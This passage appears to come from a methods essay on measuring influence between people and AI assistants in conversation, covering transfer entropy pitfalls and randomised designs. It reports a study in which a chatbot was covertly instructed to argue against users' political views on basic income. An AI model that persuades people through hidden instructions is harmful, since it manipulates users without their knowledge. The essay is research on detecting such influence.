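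Random suggestions also remove the need for a shuffled control. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such controls fail for learning agents whose behaviour changes over time. People and assistants also adjust to each other during a conversation, but the one-in-three match rate still holds because the experimenter chose the suggestions at random. However, people may ignore a silly random suggestion when they would have followed a sensible one. Drawing only from topics that still need work would reduce this problem.

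### How the earlier errors would arise

In fish, followers appeared to lead, possibly because they anticipated their leaders. An assistant could cause the same error without any unusual ability to predict what a person will do. Suppose the person writes, "Let's settle the venue, and then I want to go through the budget." This message is coded as "venue", the assistant ends its reply by suggesting the budget, and the person then asks about the budget. If the person's topics otherwise look random and the assistant guesses the next one correctly 80% of the time, transfer entropy is 0.66 bits from assistant to person and zero from person to assistant. Yet the person would have asked about the same topics whatever the assistant suggested. On turns where the suggestion was chosen at random, the matches would fall from 80% to a third, which would reveal the mistake.

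A subtler problem arises when the person gives a standing instruction. At the start, they might tell the assistant to interrupt whenever a choice goes over budget. Forty turns later, the assistant is still interrupting, and each time the person turns to the budget. The assistant appears to lead because its messages predict the person's next topic. In a sense it does lead, since the person would otherwise have carried on. But the person started the interruptions and could end them at any time. The instruction came before most of the recording and never varied, so to measure its effect, researchers would have to run some sessions with it and some without, again chosen at random.

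A shared document can also make the quicker reader look like the leader. If a venue cancels and the brief changes, the assistant may mention it in its next reply and the person may mention it one message later. Conditioning on the brief would correct this in a long record, but it triples the chance value for three categories, as the table shows. It takes less data to send some updates to only one party, chosen at random, and see whether the other follows. If only the assistant has been told of the cancellation and the person then starts discussing venues, the news must have reached them through the assistant.

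### A randomised test of influence on opinions

The largest of these experiments on people did not measure information flow. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

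The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval that just reaches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Part of the reason for the smaller effect is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and never raised it with 40% of the group. But even for people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

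Records of the first group alone would have been misleading about who was steering. The chatbot brought up basic income when people mentioned jobs, money or the effects of AI, so the person's topic would have helped to predict the chatbot's. The researchers' instruction to bring it up never changed for a given person, so it would not have helped. A transfer entropy analysis could therefore have found that users steered the chatbot towards basic income, and missed the researchers' influence. Random assignment makes the instruction vary between people, so its effect can be measured.

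It also deals with shared inputs that nobody could condition on. During the eight weeks, everyone was exposed to the same national news, and the researchers added an economics story and a list of suggested economic topics to the chatbot's home page to create more openings. These inputs could have changed opinions about basic income, but they were the same in all groups, so they cannot explain a difference between the groups. In a passive record, people who often discuss the economy would receive more of the arguments and might also be changing their views for other reasons.

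The experiment measures the effect of adding an instruction to a chatbot rather than the chatbot's whole influence, because the comparison groups also talked to a chatbot for weeks. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's views shifted in a consistent direction even when the model had no assigned position. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tested six models on 12 topics, assigned a quarter of its participants to a control condition, partly because merely talking to a chatbot might change what people think about chatbots.

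An average over thousands of people also cannot show who steered a particular conversation, or how much the users changed what the chatbot wrote. The planning procedure is designed to measure both, so it randomises single suggestions within a session. An opinion about basic income is a different outcome from the next topic in a plan, because people who keep their political views might still let an assistant decide whether to discuss the venue or the budget first.
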